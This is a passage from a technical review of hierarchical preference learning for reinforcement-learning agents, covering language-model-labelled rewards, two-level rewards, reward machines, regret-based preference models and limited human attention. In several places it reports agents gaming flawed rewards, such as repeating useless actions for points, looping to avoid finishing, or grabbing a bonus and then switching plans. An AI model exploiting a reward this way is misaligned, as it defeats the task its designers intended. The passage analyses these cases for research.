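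An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The first agent survived longer and killed more monsters, while the score-trained agent tended to rush down into more dangerous levels. Agents trained on both the learned reward and the task's own reward found a character called the oracle about 30% of the time. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. In one case, however, adding a task reward to a learned reward that produced good behavior on its own resulted in an agent that no longer did what the task intended.

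Motif learns a single flat reward. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) extended it to learn one reward per option. They described five options in words: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers, and using altars to check items for curses. Llama 3.1 compared pairs of game observations for each option, and they fitted a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each set of comparisons. Messages alone gave too little context, so they also gave the language model some of the player's statistics and what had changed over the last 100 steps.

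A larger version of Llama wrote code for the rest of the hierarchy, including rules for when each option may start and when it ends, and a higher-level policy that switches between options during training. The agent switches during training because some options are useful only after others. If it practised trading in isolation, it would also have to learn to find a shop, which the exploring option is meant to do. Once the options are trained, a user describes a new task in words and the language model writes a new higher-level policy for it, with no further training.

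This design largely avoids the shifting rewards. The program fits each option's reward before training the options, and the higher-level policy is fixed code that doesn't learn from returns. The code may still set unreachable targets, because it can call an option that doesn't work well in the current situation. In a survey of hierarchical methods, Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails when the door is stuck and needs an unusual push.

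MaestroMotif outperformed existing methods, including those trained separately for each task, on navigation, interaction and multi-stage tasks in the early part of the game. The options learned only from the language model's comparisons, so those comparisons were good enough to train useful behaviour. The results don't isolate their effect, though, because the agent also benefited from the designer's choice of options and the language model's code.

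### Whether people could supply the labels

All these labellers have advantages over people. PIPER's program can check exactly whether the robot is at the goal, and it always applies the same rule. It can also break a tie between a pair using a difference of a few thousandths of a point, which nobody could see in a video. A person would call most of those pairs equal or choose at random, so the higher-level policy would learn much less about which subgoals are reachable.

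The number of labels is another obstacle. Bougie and Ichise gave their volunteers at most five seconds per answer. At five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take almost 14 hours for each task. Comparing two whole attempts with up to 15 subgoals each would probably take longer. None of the experiments with PIPER's labels shows how either method would perform with a few hundred answers, some of them wrong.

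*PIPER* does include a flat baseline, described as using "actual human preferences", that failed on every task. But the paper also groups this baseline with methods based on dense rewards. Either way, a flat agent's failure would be little evidence of how well people judge subgoals.

Language-model labels are closer to human judgements because they can reflect considerations that nobody has turned into a formula. Still, a high score in NetHack shows only that the labels were useful for training. Players might not have given the same ones. For a robot, the most valuable human answers may be those that contradict the program. PIPER gives the example of a person who prefers a route without collisions. Its sparse reward gives the same score to a robot that scrapes along the wall and one that avoids it, if both reach the goal at the same time.

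## Preferences about subtasks that a flat reward cannot express

A designer who doesn't want a robot to scrape along walls can penalize contact, because the current state shows whether the robot is touching a wall. Other preferences depend on what the robot did earlier. Suppose a rescue robot has to deliver food and medical supplies, and the person in charge wants it to finish delivering one kind before starting on the other. After each delivery, the robot should fetch more of what it just delivered. But its state may contain only a map, its position and what it is carrying. Once it puts its load down, that state may look the same whether it delivered food or medicine, and a flat reward then has to treat both cases alike.

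### One reward for each level

Qian and colleagues deal with this by giving the two levels of the agent separate rewards:

$$r_H(o^-, s, o) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_L(s, o, a)$$

The higher-level reward $r_H$ depends on the option $o^-$ that the agent has just finished, the current state $s$, and the option $o$ that it chooses next. It can therefore give 5 points for fetching food after a food delivery and none after a medicine delivery.

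The lower-level reward $r_L$ depends on the state, the option in progress and the action $a$, so it can express preferences about how the agent carries out a subtask. In one test, a household robot should stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool while fetching or carrying an egg, but may pass close to it when dealing with an apple.

The agent adds $r_H$ to the task reward and $r_L$ to a reward for finishing the current subtask. A flat reward is a special case in which $r_L$ does not depend on the option and $r_H$ is the total flat reward the agent collects while the option runs.

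### The proof

Suppose two options, $o_1$ and $o_1'$, end in the same state $s^*$. A person wants the agent to follow $o_1$ with $o_2$, and $o_1'$ with $o_2'$. In the rescue example, $s^*$ is the robot standing empty-handed at the delivery point. Option $o_1$ is delivering food and $o_2$ is fetching food, while $o_1'$ is delivering medicine and $o_2'$ is fetching medicine.

Let $Q(s^*, o)$ be the total reward the agent can expect from $s^*$ onwards if it chooses $o$. Under a flat reward, this total depends only on what happens from $s^*$ onwards, so it is the same whichever option came before. To make the agent follow the preference in both cases, the reward would have to satisfy

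$$Q(s^*, o_2) > Q(s^*, o_2') \quad \text{and} \quad Q(s^*, o_2') > Q(s^*, o_2)$$

which is impossible. A two-level reward avoids the contradiction because $r_H(o_1, s^*, \cdot)$ and $r_H(o_1', s^*, \cdot)$ are separate quantities. The designer can make the first favour $o_2$ and the second favour $o_2'$, by enough to outweigh any difference in the rewards that follow.

A similar argument applies to the lower level. An empty-handed robot that steps past the stool may be on its way to an egg or to an apple. The state and action are the same, so a flat reward must penalise the step in both cases or in neither.

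### How far the proof reaches

The proof depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state records the previous option, $s^*$ becomes two different states, and an ordinary reward on states and actions can express the preference. Qian and colleagues do this when they train the higher-level policy, using a decision process in which each state is a pair of the previous option and the environment state. Likewise, $r_L$ is a flat reward on a state that includes the current option. The result therefore shows that some state descriptions omit information that a preference depends on, but not that flat rewards in general cannot express preferences about subtasks.

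The two-level reward includes only one previous option, so it can't express preferences that depend on a longer history either, unless the state records that history. For example, a person might want the robot to bring medicine after every two loads of food, or never to enter the same room twice. The state would then have to include a count of the loads or a list of the rooms.

A flat reward can also produce behaviour that satisfies an instruction without expressing the whole preference. Suppose a person wants a robot to finish fetching either food or medicine before starting on the other. A reward that makes the robot fetch food while any remains, and then medicine, satisfies this without requiring memory. But it always puts food first, even when the other order would be quicker or the person doesn't mind which comes first.

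*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) makes this distinction precise. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. A designer can make any single policy optimal by giving one point for the action it would choose in each state and none for any other. But a person may instead accept several policies, rank policies, or rank trajectories, and Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks of each kind have no suitable Markov reward. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

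One of their examples has two decisions with two possible actions each, and only one of the four combinations is unacceptable. For instance, someone might ask a robot to lock at least one of two doors, when its state at the second door doesn't show whether it locked the first. If a flat reward scores locking both doors the same as locking only the front, then locking the back adds nothing. If it also scores locking both the same as locking only the back, then locking the front adds nothing, so locking neither door gets the same score too. A flat reward works if the acceptable policies may have different scores. One point per locked door gives them 2, 1 and 1, and gives 0 to the policy that locks neither. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes further and derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks.

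Whether a flat reward can express a particular preference can depend on small details. Qian and colleagues' example rescue map has two food parcels and two medical parcels. If one food parcel and both medical parcels remain, the last delivery must have been food. The last delivery is unclear only when one of each remains, and the robot can reach that point only by breaking the rule. A flat reward could therefore favour both acceptable orders equally on this map.

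Their household task shows the limit better. The robot has two apples and two eggs to move and should alternate between them. Suppose the state shows only which items are left, and items of the same kind are interchangeable. The two correct orders are apple-egg-apple-egg and egg-apple-egg-apple. Together, they contain the same choices in the same states as two incorrect orders, apple-egg-egg-apple and egg-apple-apple-egg. Any flat reward therefore gives the two pairs the same combined total, so it can't rank both correct orders above both of these incorrect ones.

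### Rewards written by a language model

Qian and colleagues tested two-level rewards in three simulated domains. In Rescue World, the robot had to finish one kind of supply before starting the other, and avoid danger zones while carrying supplies. In iTHOR, a household, it had to alternate between apples and eggs and follow the rule about the stool. In Kitchen, it had to chop tomatoes, onions and lettuce in that order for a salad. Kitchen used ready-made lower-level controllers, so it tested only the ordering preference.

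GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, wrote these rewards as code from written instructions, without anyone comparing clips. It produced 24 candidates for each method and domain, eight in each of three trials. The program rejected code that had syntax errors or used unavailable variables, then trained agents on the remaining rewards and checked whether the agents could complete the task. It trained the lower-level policies first, so their skills did not keep changing while the higher level learned.

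The flat candidates had many more code errors than the two-level ones in all three domains, and the flat ones that ran were less likely to produce an agent that completed the task. The table shows how often the trained agents reached the highest possible ordering score. The GPT-4o columns cover only candidates whose agents completed the task.

| Source of the reward | Rescue World | iTHOR | Kitchen |
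|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat, written by GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Two-level, written by GPT-4o | 76.9% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Flat, written by experts | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two-level, written by experts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Rescue World, the percentages for GPT-4o correspond to 1 of 8 flat candidates and 10 of 13 two-level ones, and in Kitchen to 1 of 10 and 13 of 14. Leaving out the failures makes both methods look more reliable than they were, but it doesn't explain the two-level method's advantage. Out of all 24 candidates, the two-level method succeeded 42% of the time in Rescue World and 54% in Kitchen, while the flat method succeeded 4% of the time in each.

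With two supplies of each kind, a robot choosing at random would keep the kinds together a third of the time. The experts' flat reward scored only 12.5% in Rescue World, so the ordering instruction had no apparent effect. The experts evidently didn't use the trick of always fetching one kind first.

In Kitchen, the advantage of a two-level reward is that it is easier for GPT-4o to write. A flat reward can also work, because the state records which ingredients the robot has already chopped, and the experts wrote one that worked every time. GPT-4o usually failed to do so because its code had to recognise chopping from grid coordinates and single movements, whereas the two-level version could refer directly to an option called "Chop Onion". The paper's example of a flat Kitchen reward confuses rows with columns, so when the robot moves up towards a chopping board, the code checks the square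 to its left.

In other examples, GPT-4o wrote flat rewards without the information they needed. One for Rescue World sets the last delivered item to −1, with a comment that the value will be inferred from context, and never changes it. The code runs, but the bonus for fetching the same kind of item again is impossible to earn. Another, for iTHOR, treats an apple as the last item delivered whenever there is an apple in the sink. It also gives 5 points for many attempts to pick something up or put it down, whether or not they succeed, so a robot could collect points by repeating a useless action. The task itself gives only 10 points for each item delivered.

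#### How fair the comparison was

In Rescue World and iTHOR, the flat method received both preferences in one description and had to cover them in a single function. The two-level method received one preference at a time and wrote a function for each. Some of the gap may therefore come from the two-level method giving GPT-4o simpler tasks. A fairer test would have used the sum of two flat functions, each written by GPT-4o for one preference.

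Kitchen does not have this problem, because both methods received the same ordering instruction and each wrote one function. The difference there came from access to named options. It would probably be smaller with a more capable language model, since an expert could easily write the flat reward.

The lower-level results fit the theory more closely. In Rescue World, the state includes whether the robot is carrying something, so a flat reward can express the rule about danger zones. Of the candidates that completed the task, 62.5% of the flat ones and 76.9% of the two-level ones followed the rule perfectly. For the stool in iTHOR, the figures were 0% and 75%. GPT-4o's flat rewards led to larger stool penalties, on average, than training without a designed reward. The experts' flat reward achieved a perfect score, but only by keeping the robot away from the stool all the time, including when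 it was fetching apples.

#### The rating study

Qian and colleagues also recruited 40 people online to rate videos of the agents, and kept the responses of the 30 who passed the attention checks. Of these, 15 had watched Rescue World and 15 had watched Kitchen. They read the instructions and then rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed them, without knowing which method had produced each agent.

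| Instruction | Flat | Two-level |
|---|---|---|
| Finish one kind of supply first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World, overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Chop in the set order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar for the two methods. The videos again showed only agents that completed the task. The study is evidence that people can see the difference in behaviour, but participants were judging compliance with someone else's instructions, so their ratings are weak evidence about whether people have such preferences themselves or could teach them through comparisons.

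### What fitting such a reward to comparisons would take

The natural extension of flat preference learning would score a whole clip by adding up both rewards:

$$\hat R(\tau) = \sum_k \hat r_H(o_{k-1}, s_k, o_k) + \sum_t \hat r_L(s_t, o_t, a_t)$$

Here $k$ counts the options in clip $\tau$ and $t$ counts its individual steps. The program would put these totals into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit both functions to the answers.

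A flat reward can't express a preference that depends on the previous option if the state doesn't reveal that option. Suppose that after a robot delivers food, people prefer to see it fetch food rather than medicine in 88% of comparisons, which is log-odds of 2. After it delivers medicine, they prefer to see it fetch medicine in 88% of comparisons. In a flat model, the reward for the first delivery cancels out of each comparison, so fetching food would have to be worth 2 more than fetching medicine in the first case and 2 less in the second. With equal numbers of comparisons in the two cases, the best fit is a gap of zero, and the model predicts an even split in both.

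A researcher might mistake these consistent answers for random ones. The cycle condition doesn't detect the problem, because the answers fit perfectly if each clip gets a single score, with 2 for clips that stay with one kind and 0 for clips that switch. A flat reward can't fit them because it has to build each clip's score from separate steps. Researchers could check for this by fitting the reward with and without the previous option as an input, then testing which version better predicts answers not used to fit either one.

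Each clip in a question would also need to show the end of one option and enough of the next to make the choice clear. Subtasks last up to about 10 steps in Rescue World and 30 in iTHOR, so clips could need up to 20 steps in Rescue World and 60 in iTHOR. For lower-level preferences, the person would have to know what the agent is trying to do, because a video of a robot passing a stool doesn't show whether it is going for an egg or an apple. A caption could state the goal if the program records the agent's options.

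Even unlimited comparisons of whole clips can't determine how to divide the reward between the levels. If fetching food always takes 10 steps, adding 10 to its higher-level reward and subtracting 1 from each of its steps leaves every total unchanged. But each level trains on its own reward, so the change would push the higher-level policy toward fetching food. The penalty on each step would also favor a shorter route if the lower-level policy could find one. Asking separate questions about each level could reduce this ambiguity. Some would compare two ways of carrying out the same option, and others would compare two next options after the same history.

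No published study appears to have fitted a reward of this kind to people's comparisons, though several have fitted parts of one. Bougie and Ichise, and later Zhou and colleagues, learned scores for a state and the next subgoal, but left out the previous subgoal. MaestroMotif learned a separate reward for each option, which covers the lower level, but a language model made the comparisons and code chose the options. *SPLASH!* learns from demonstrations built from options, but its reward depends on the state alone. It also ranks recordings of an agent doing nothing lowest, so the learned reward favours action.

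### Reward machines

A reward machine is another way to give a reward some memory. It has a small set of internal states, and named events move it between them and determine the reward. For the rescue robot, three internal states would be enough: no delivery yet, food delivered last, and medicine delivered last. Fetching food would earn 5 points if food was delivered last and nothing if medicine was. If the agent's state includes the machine's internal state, the reward is again an ordinary Markov reward.

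A reward machine can track more than the previous option, such as whether a robot has collected both the coffee and the mail, in either order, before going to an office. But somebody has to specify the events and internal states, or a program has to learn them. Qian and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used reward machines to speed up learning when the structure of the reward is already known. How easily people could specify a reward machine remains untested.

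In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) show that a program can learn reward machines partly from comparisons. Their algorithm, REMAP, asks a teacher which of two sequences of events ranks higher, or whether they rank equally. It treats the value of each sequence as an unknown, merges the unknowns that must be equal, and builds the smallest machine consistent with the answers so far. The teacher then either accepts this machine or gives a sequence that the machine gets wrong, along with the correct reward.

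If the correct machine has $n$ internal states and $m$ possible rewards, REMAP makes at most $n+m-1$ such proposals, or six for five internal states and two rewards. The number of comparisons grows somewhat faster than the square of $n$. On 14 gridworld tasks, REMAP always found the correct machine when the teacher could check a proposal exactly. When the teacher could only test proposals on random sequences, REMAP became more reliable with more tests.

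REMAP's teacher was a program, and a person would find the role difficult. REMAP assumes the teacher's answers are perfectly consistent, while the Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes. The teacher also has to compare sequences by the reward at the end of each, given everything that came before, rather than by the total reward along the way. A person comparing two videos would usually judge the whole performance instead. Finally, few people could look at a proposed reward machine and find a sequence for which it gives the wrong reward.

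### What committing to an option costs

A two-level agent usually finishes one option before choosing another, which can be wasteful. If a robot is fetching food and wind blows it next to a medical parcel, changing plans may be better. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss from this commitment into two parts. Execution loss comes from not reconsidering the option while acting. Policy loss comes from training the agent to make choices that suit commitment, which may be poor for an agent that is free to switch.

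Their gridworld example separates the two. The table shows the average number of steps to finish the task, so lower is better.

| Training | Finishes each option | Reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| For finishing each option | 12 | 11 |
| For reconsidering at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the first agent reconsider saves one step, which is the execution loss. Retraining it with reconsideration allowed saves another three, which is the policy loss. But an agent trained this way does worst of all if it then has to finish every option.

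Liu and Jing prove that the two losses are never negative in a two-level agent, provided that the higher-level policy is optimal for its training conditions and the lower-level policies stay fixed. They also tested learned policies in a simulated four-room building where random events could move the agent. With eight options and a one-in-six chance per move of landing somewhere random, an agent that finished every option took 86 steps on average. The same agent took 69 when it could reconsider, and one trained for reconsidering took 45. In tests with a four-legged robot, reconsidering raised success from 49% to 72% on a randomised version of a task, but only from 92% to 94% on the standard version.

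Commitment still helped during training. Agents that reconsidered at every step from the start learned less well in the four rooms because they rarely followed one plan long enough to discover where it led. Liu and Jing therefore recommend collecting experience with commitment and removing it when the trained agent is deployed.

This advice could cause problems when the reward depends on the previous option. In the paper's Rescue World example, the higher-level reward gives 5 points for choosing to fetch food right after delivering food. An agent free to switch could collect the points and change to fetching medicine one step later. Its previous option would then be the abandoned trip for food, not the delivery, so the reward would not reflect the broken rule. Qian and colleagues' agents can't do this because they have to finish each option. Liu and Jing's proof doesn't cover this case because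 it assumes rewards that depend only on the state and action. An agent could still switch freely if the reward depended on the last completed delivery instead of the last option, which a reward machine can track.

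## What the methods assume about planning, foresight and attention

Liu and Jing could decide whether their agents finished each option or reconsidered at every step. Nobody can set this for a person, so a program that learns from people has to assume how they plan, how far ahead they look when they judge a clip, and how closely they watch it. The simplest methods assume that people choose one action at a time, count only the reward inside the clip, and give every comparison the same attention. Where these assumptions are wrong, the fitted reward will be wrong too, and questions about options or subgoals can reduce or increase the error.

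### Planning: choosing options as well as single actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's actions and doesn't require them to compare anything. The Bayesian version assigns a probability to each candidate reward and updates these probabilities based on the person's actions. It usually assumes that the person chooses each action separately and picks better actions more often.

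Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the person choose options too:

$$P(o \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,o)}}{\sum_{o' \in \Omega} e^{\beta Q(s,o')}}$$

$\Omega$ is the person's set of options, including single actions, which count as one-step options. $Q(s,o)$ is their expected return after choosing $o$ in state $s$, allowing for mistakes in their later choices. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose. Once they start a longer option, such as driving a familiar route, they carry it out more reliably than if they chose the same steps one by one.

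#### A detour that makes sense

Cundy and Filan's running example is a taxi driver on a five-by-five grid, where each move gives a reward of −1 and delivering the passenger gives 20. The driver works in the cell to the right of one destination and knows the way to work well, so they may drive to work and then go back one cell to the destination.

Suppose a driver's destination is four moves away, and the workplace is one move past it. Going to the workplace first and then back takes six moves, so a flat model treats the detour as a mistake. But if the driver goes the wrong way on a quarter of the moves they choose one at a time, they gain only half a cell per move on average, and the direct route takes about eight moves. The detour is faster for this driver because it takes about seven, with five reliable moves to work and about two more for the last cell.

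A program that doesn't model the option has to attribute the extra moves to something else. In Cundy and Filan's version of the task, up to five cells carry no penalty for entering, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver enjoys them. If two cells on the detour carried no penalty, both routes would have a total penalty of 4. The flat program may therefore infer that the driver likes the streets near work. Cundy and Filan give a similar example of someone who takes a taxi across the city and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. This person doesn't necessarily enjoy sitting in taxis.

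The program sees only the driver's moves, not the options behind them. The six moves could be six separate choices, or a drive to work followed by one more choice. The program therefore adds up the probability of every sequence of options that could have produced the moves:

$$P(\text{moves}) = \sum_i P(\text{moves} \mid \text{sequence } i) \prod_k P(o_{i,k} \mid s_{i,k})$$

#### Comparison with the flat method

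Cundy and Filan simulated a driver who planned with options and ran both methods on five of the driver's routes. As they added routes, the probability assigned to the true reward stayed high under the hierarchical method but fell toward zero under the flat one.

They then tried a harder version in which the program wasn't given the driver's options. It considered every set of up to three options, where each option meant driving to one of 16 cells. When the program used the driver's true value of $\beta$, the hierarchical method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, and the flat method gave it less than 0.03. The simulated driver planned exactly as the hierarchical model assumes, so these results show how the flat method can fail if people plan with options, but they aren't evidence that people plan this way.

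The evidence from people comes from Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The program watched the first few clicks and had to tell the player's target from another article equally far from the current page, so guessing would be right half the time. The flat method was right 62% of the time. Adding options that led to popular articles, such as "United States" and "Europe", raised this to 66%. The model fitted the training games best with about 150 such options. The gain is real but modest, and it doesn't establish that players planned with such options, because they would also help to predict someone who just clicks on familiar titles.

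The method is hard to scale because the number of possible option sequences grows exponentially. Cundy and Filan say that their way of inferring unknown options would not work with the 150 options that suited Wikispeedia.

#### What this means for comparisons

All this evidence concerns observed behaviour, not stated preferences. Someone comparing two clips doesn't have to plan the routes in them, so their planning habits may matter less. The problem could return when people are asked where the agent should go next. Someone may recommend the kitchen because they know their way from there, although the agent could go straight to its goal. A program that treats this as a preference for the kitchen repeats the flat program's mistake about the taxi driver. Cundy and Filan's sum over possible plans might correct for this, but they didn't apply it to such answers.

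### Foresight: summed reward or regret

Counting only the reward inside a clip can't explain why a viewer might approve of a robot that is merely walking towards a door. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip fell short of the best available. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

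$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the reward summed over the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best possible policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. The model then puts differences in regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of differences in reward, so people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

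Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and an agent starts ten moves from its goal. One clip shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the flat model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. The second ends 12 moves from the goal, so its regret is $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

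When luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues measure each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. They acknowledge that this assumes people judge decisions rather than outcomes. It also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

#### The evidence from people

Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare clips from a grid-based delivery game. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, running into a sheep lost 50, and each ordinary move lost an amount that depended on the road. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards fitted with it tended to produce better policies.

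This is direct evidence about human judgement, which few of the structured methods have. But it comes from one small game in which moves had predictable results, so it doesn't show whether people allow for luck when they judge a move. The best move is also easier to see on a grid than in a video of a robot hand.

#### What each kind of answer can reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to find a reward with the right optimal policies, while unlimited answers based on summed reward may not be. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The agent should take the gamble if the prize is 11, which makes it worth 0.5 on average, but refuse if the prize is 9, which makes it worth −0.5.

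A judge who always picks the clip with the higher reward ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their answers can't show whether the gamble is worthwhile. A judge who always picks the clip with lower regret ranks winning and losing equally, because both result from the same decision, and places them above playing safe when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9. Random errors in the judge's choices can help the summed-reward method here, because their frequency shows how large the differences in reward are.

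Errors in the answers don't help when attempts can end at different times, because the answers still don't show whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. For example, adding 2 to a reward of -1 per move makes it +1, and the agent then does best by never reaching its goal. This changes which moves are best, so it also changes the answers that the regret model predicts.

The regret model is harder to fit. Each time the program adjusts the reward, the best policy may change, and the program has to estimate $V^*$ again.

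#### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people answer according to regret, a program built on the assumption that they add up reward learns the optimal advantage. This is the difference in expected return between taking an action and taking the best one. In the grid example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2.

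An agent trained with the exact advantage as its reward still learns the right behaviour. The best actions in each state score 0 and all others score less, so the agent maximises its total by always taking a best action. It can learn faster than with the true reward, because it gets immediate feedback on every mistake. This may explain why flat preference learning works so well despite its doubtful assumption about people.

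Comparing equally long clips can't determine a constant added to every value, so the fitted values might all be 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. An agent that moves back and forth gains 1 point every two steps and has no reason to finish. If the values are too low, an agent that ought to keep going may look for a way to end the attempt.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small gridworlds, with simulated answers based on regret. They compared training on the learned values as a reward with simply choosing the highest-valued action in each state, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to all the values. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, they correctly predicted the better approach from whether the agent could gain reward by going in a loop. Adding clips that continue past the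 end of an attempt, with zero reward for the extra steps, moved the highest values closer to 0 and reduced the problem.

An advantage also depends on what is possible in the training environment. If someone locks a door that used to be the quickest way out, an agent following the learned values will still tend to walk to it. With the true reward, the agent could work out a new route.

#### What a person reports about a subgoal

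This question is harder to avoid when a method asks people about subgoals. Choosing a subgoal rarely earns any reward by itself, so people must be thinking about what follows, and they could do so in more than one way. One example is the robot that could aim for a door worth 10 or a table worth 4. Early in training, it reached the door 20% of the time and the table 90% of the time.

| What the person reports | Door | Table | Predicted choice |
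|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the moment of choosing | 0 | 0 | Even split |
| Regret, compared with a fully skilled agent | 0 | 6 | Door, 99.8% |
| Expected return with the robot's present skills | 2.0 | 3.6 | Table, 83% |

Yan and Lipton's two kinds of plan comparison, based on present skills or perfect execution, differ in the same way. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) is more flexible. It assumes that people compare clips by the reward inside each one plus a value $V$ for the state where it ends. $V$ can be the person's own estimate of what will follow, so it doesn't have to match the value under the best possible policy. *SP3O* (2026), which learns from preferences without fitting a reward model, makes an assumption between summed reward and regret. It argues that this assumption requires people to know less about the environment than the regret model does.

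The difference matters when a program adds up the scores. Suppose a robot is on its way to a prize of 10, and people score each subgoal by the return they expect from there. Every subgoal along a reliable route then scores about 10, so a route with four subgoals totals about 40 and one with six about 60. A program that treats the scores as rewards will favour the longer route, because it counts the same prize once for every subgoal.

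Regret can also fail to show which job was worth doing. If people judge each piece only by how well the robot carried it out, perfect vacuuming and perfect dishwashing both have a regret of 0. If they measure regret against the best plan for the whole task, the less useful job has a higher regret, but they have to know what that plan is.

None of these studies established which one people report when they compare subgoals, and this may depend on the instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and question designs that encourage people to answer according to a chosen preference model. For subgoals, the designer could at least tell people whether to assume the robot's present skills or perfect execution.

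Another solution is to ask about whole attempts. If two attempts start in the same state, run to the end and involve no randomness, the future values drop out of the regret formula and both models give the same prediction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences over whole attempts, partly to avoid errors from a wrong model of the judge. Its labels were simulated, though, so it did not test whether people can pay attention throughout a long attempt.

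### Attention: what people notice

Xing models the effect of limited attention by changing the log-odds for each pair of alternatives:

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j)$$

$R_i$ is the reward the person would give alternative $i$ if they considered it fully. The attention multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much of the reward gap between two alternatives affects their answer, and it can differ between pairs. The default $\eta_{ij}$ covers influences unrelated to the gap, such as a habit of choosing the left-hand clip. With no default and an attention of 1, the formula is Bradley-Terry. If attention is 0, the answer gives no information about the reward.

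The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of looking more closely against the effort. The multiplier is lower when the relevant information is harder to get. Xing presents the formula as a simplified model based on this theory, not as a result that always follows from it.

#### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

If attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales the reward, which is harmless. Unequal attention can break the cycle condition. It also explains Xing's example in which the fitted scores rank B above A, although A is better. The last column below gives the predictions of the best Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons.

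| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Choose the better one | Fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. People give ten times as much attention to comparing B with C as to comparing A with C, so C appears to lose to B by a much wider margin than to A. The difference in attention could arise if B and C were short clips from the same camera angle and A was a long clip from another. Nested logit has a similar effect, because it magnifies differences between alternatives in the same group.

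#### Why more labels don't help

Attention and the reward gap affect the answers only through their product. If people prefer one clip 73% of the time, the gap could be 1 with an attention of 1, or 10 with an attention of 0.1. An even split could mean that the clips are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. Even with no defaults, any scores that put each pair in the order the majority chose can fit the answers perfectly if attention can differ between pairs. If defaults can vary too, any scores will fit. Neither a larger neural network nor more answers to the same questions can resolve this.

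The cycle test can also fail to detect a default. If people have a fixed liking for smooth video, each clip in effect gets a bonus for smoothness. These bonuses satisfy the cycle condition, so the program adds them to the reward and the fit looks perfect.

A program needs more answers when people pay less attention, even if it knows how much attention they paid. Xing proves a lower limit on the number of answers needed to tell which of two alternatives is better. For a gap of 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, the limit is 4 answers when attention is 1 and 325 when attention is 0.1. Programs that look for uncertain or evenly split comparisons could therefore waste many of their questions, because some of those splits may come from differences that people can't see.

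#### What the Chatbot Arena votes can show

Unequal attention could explain the loops in the Chatbot Arena votes, but so could disagreement among voters. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair from 100 to 50 ($p = 0.046$) or 200 ($p = 0.008$). No single loop of three models was statistically significant after he corrected for the number he had examined.

Dong and colleagues study preference cycles that come from disagreement among people. In one of their examples, two-thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. A reward model that can't distinguish 1 from 3 misses the preference between them. A model that can distinguish all three still can't fit the cycle. The best fit scores all three equally, so the error is as large as the first model's, though its cause is different.

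Rewards that record the previous option or the current subgoal also distinguish more cases than flat rewards do, so they can run into more of these cycles. A finer model's best possible fit is still never worse than a coarser one's, because the finer model can assign the same scores. Dong and colleagues found lower error at an intermediate level of detail, probably because of how they fitted the scores. Finer models may also need more answers, because each answer gives information about fewer cases.

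Asking one person the same questions repeatedly would help separate the two causes. If that person's answers still contain loops, disagreement between people can't explain them.

#### Response times and gaze

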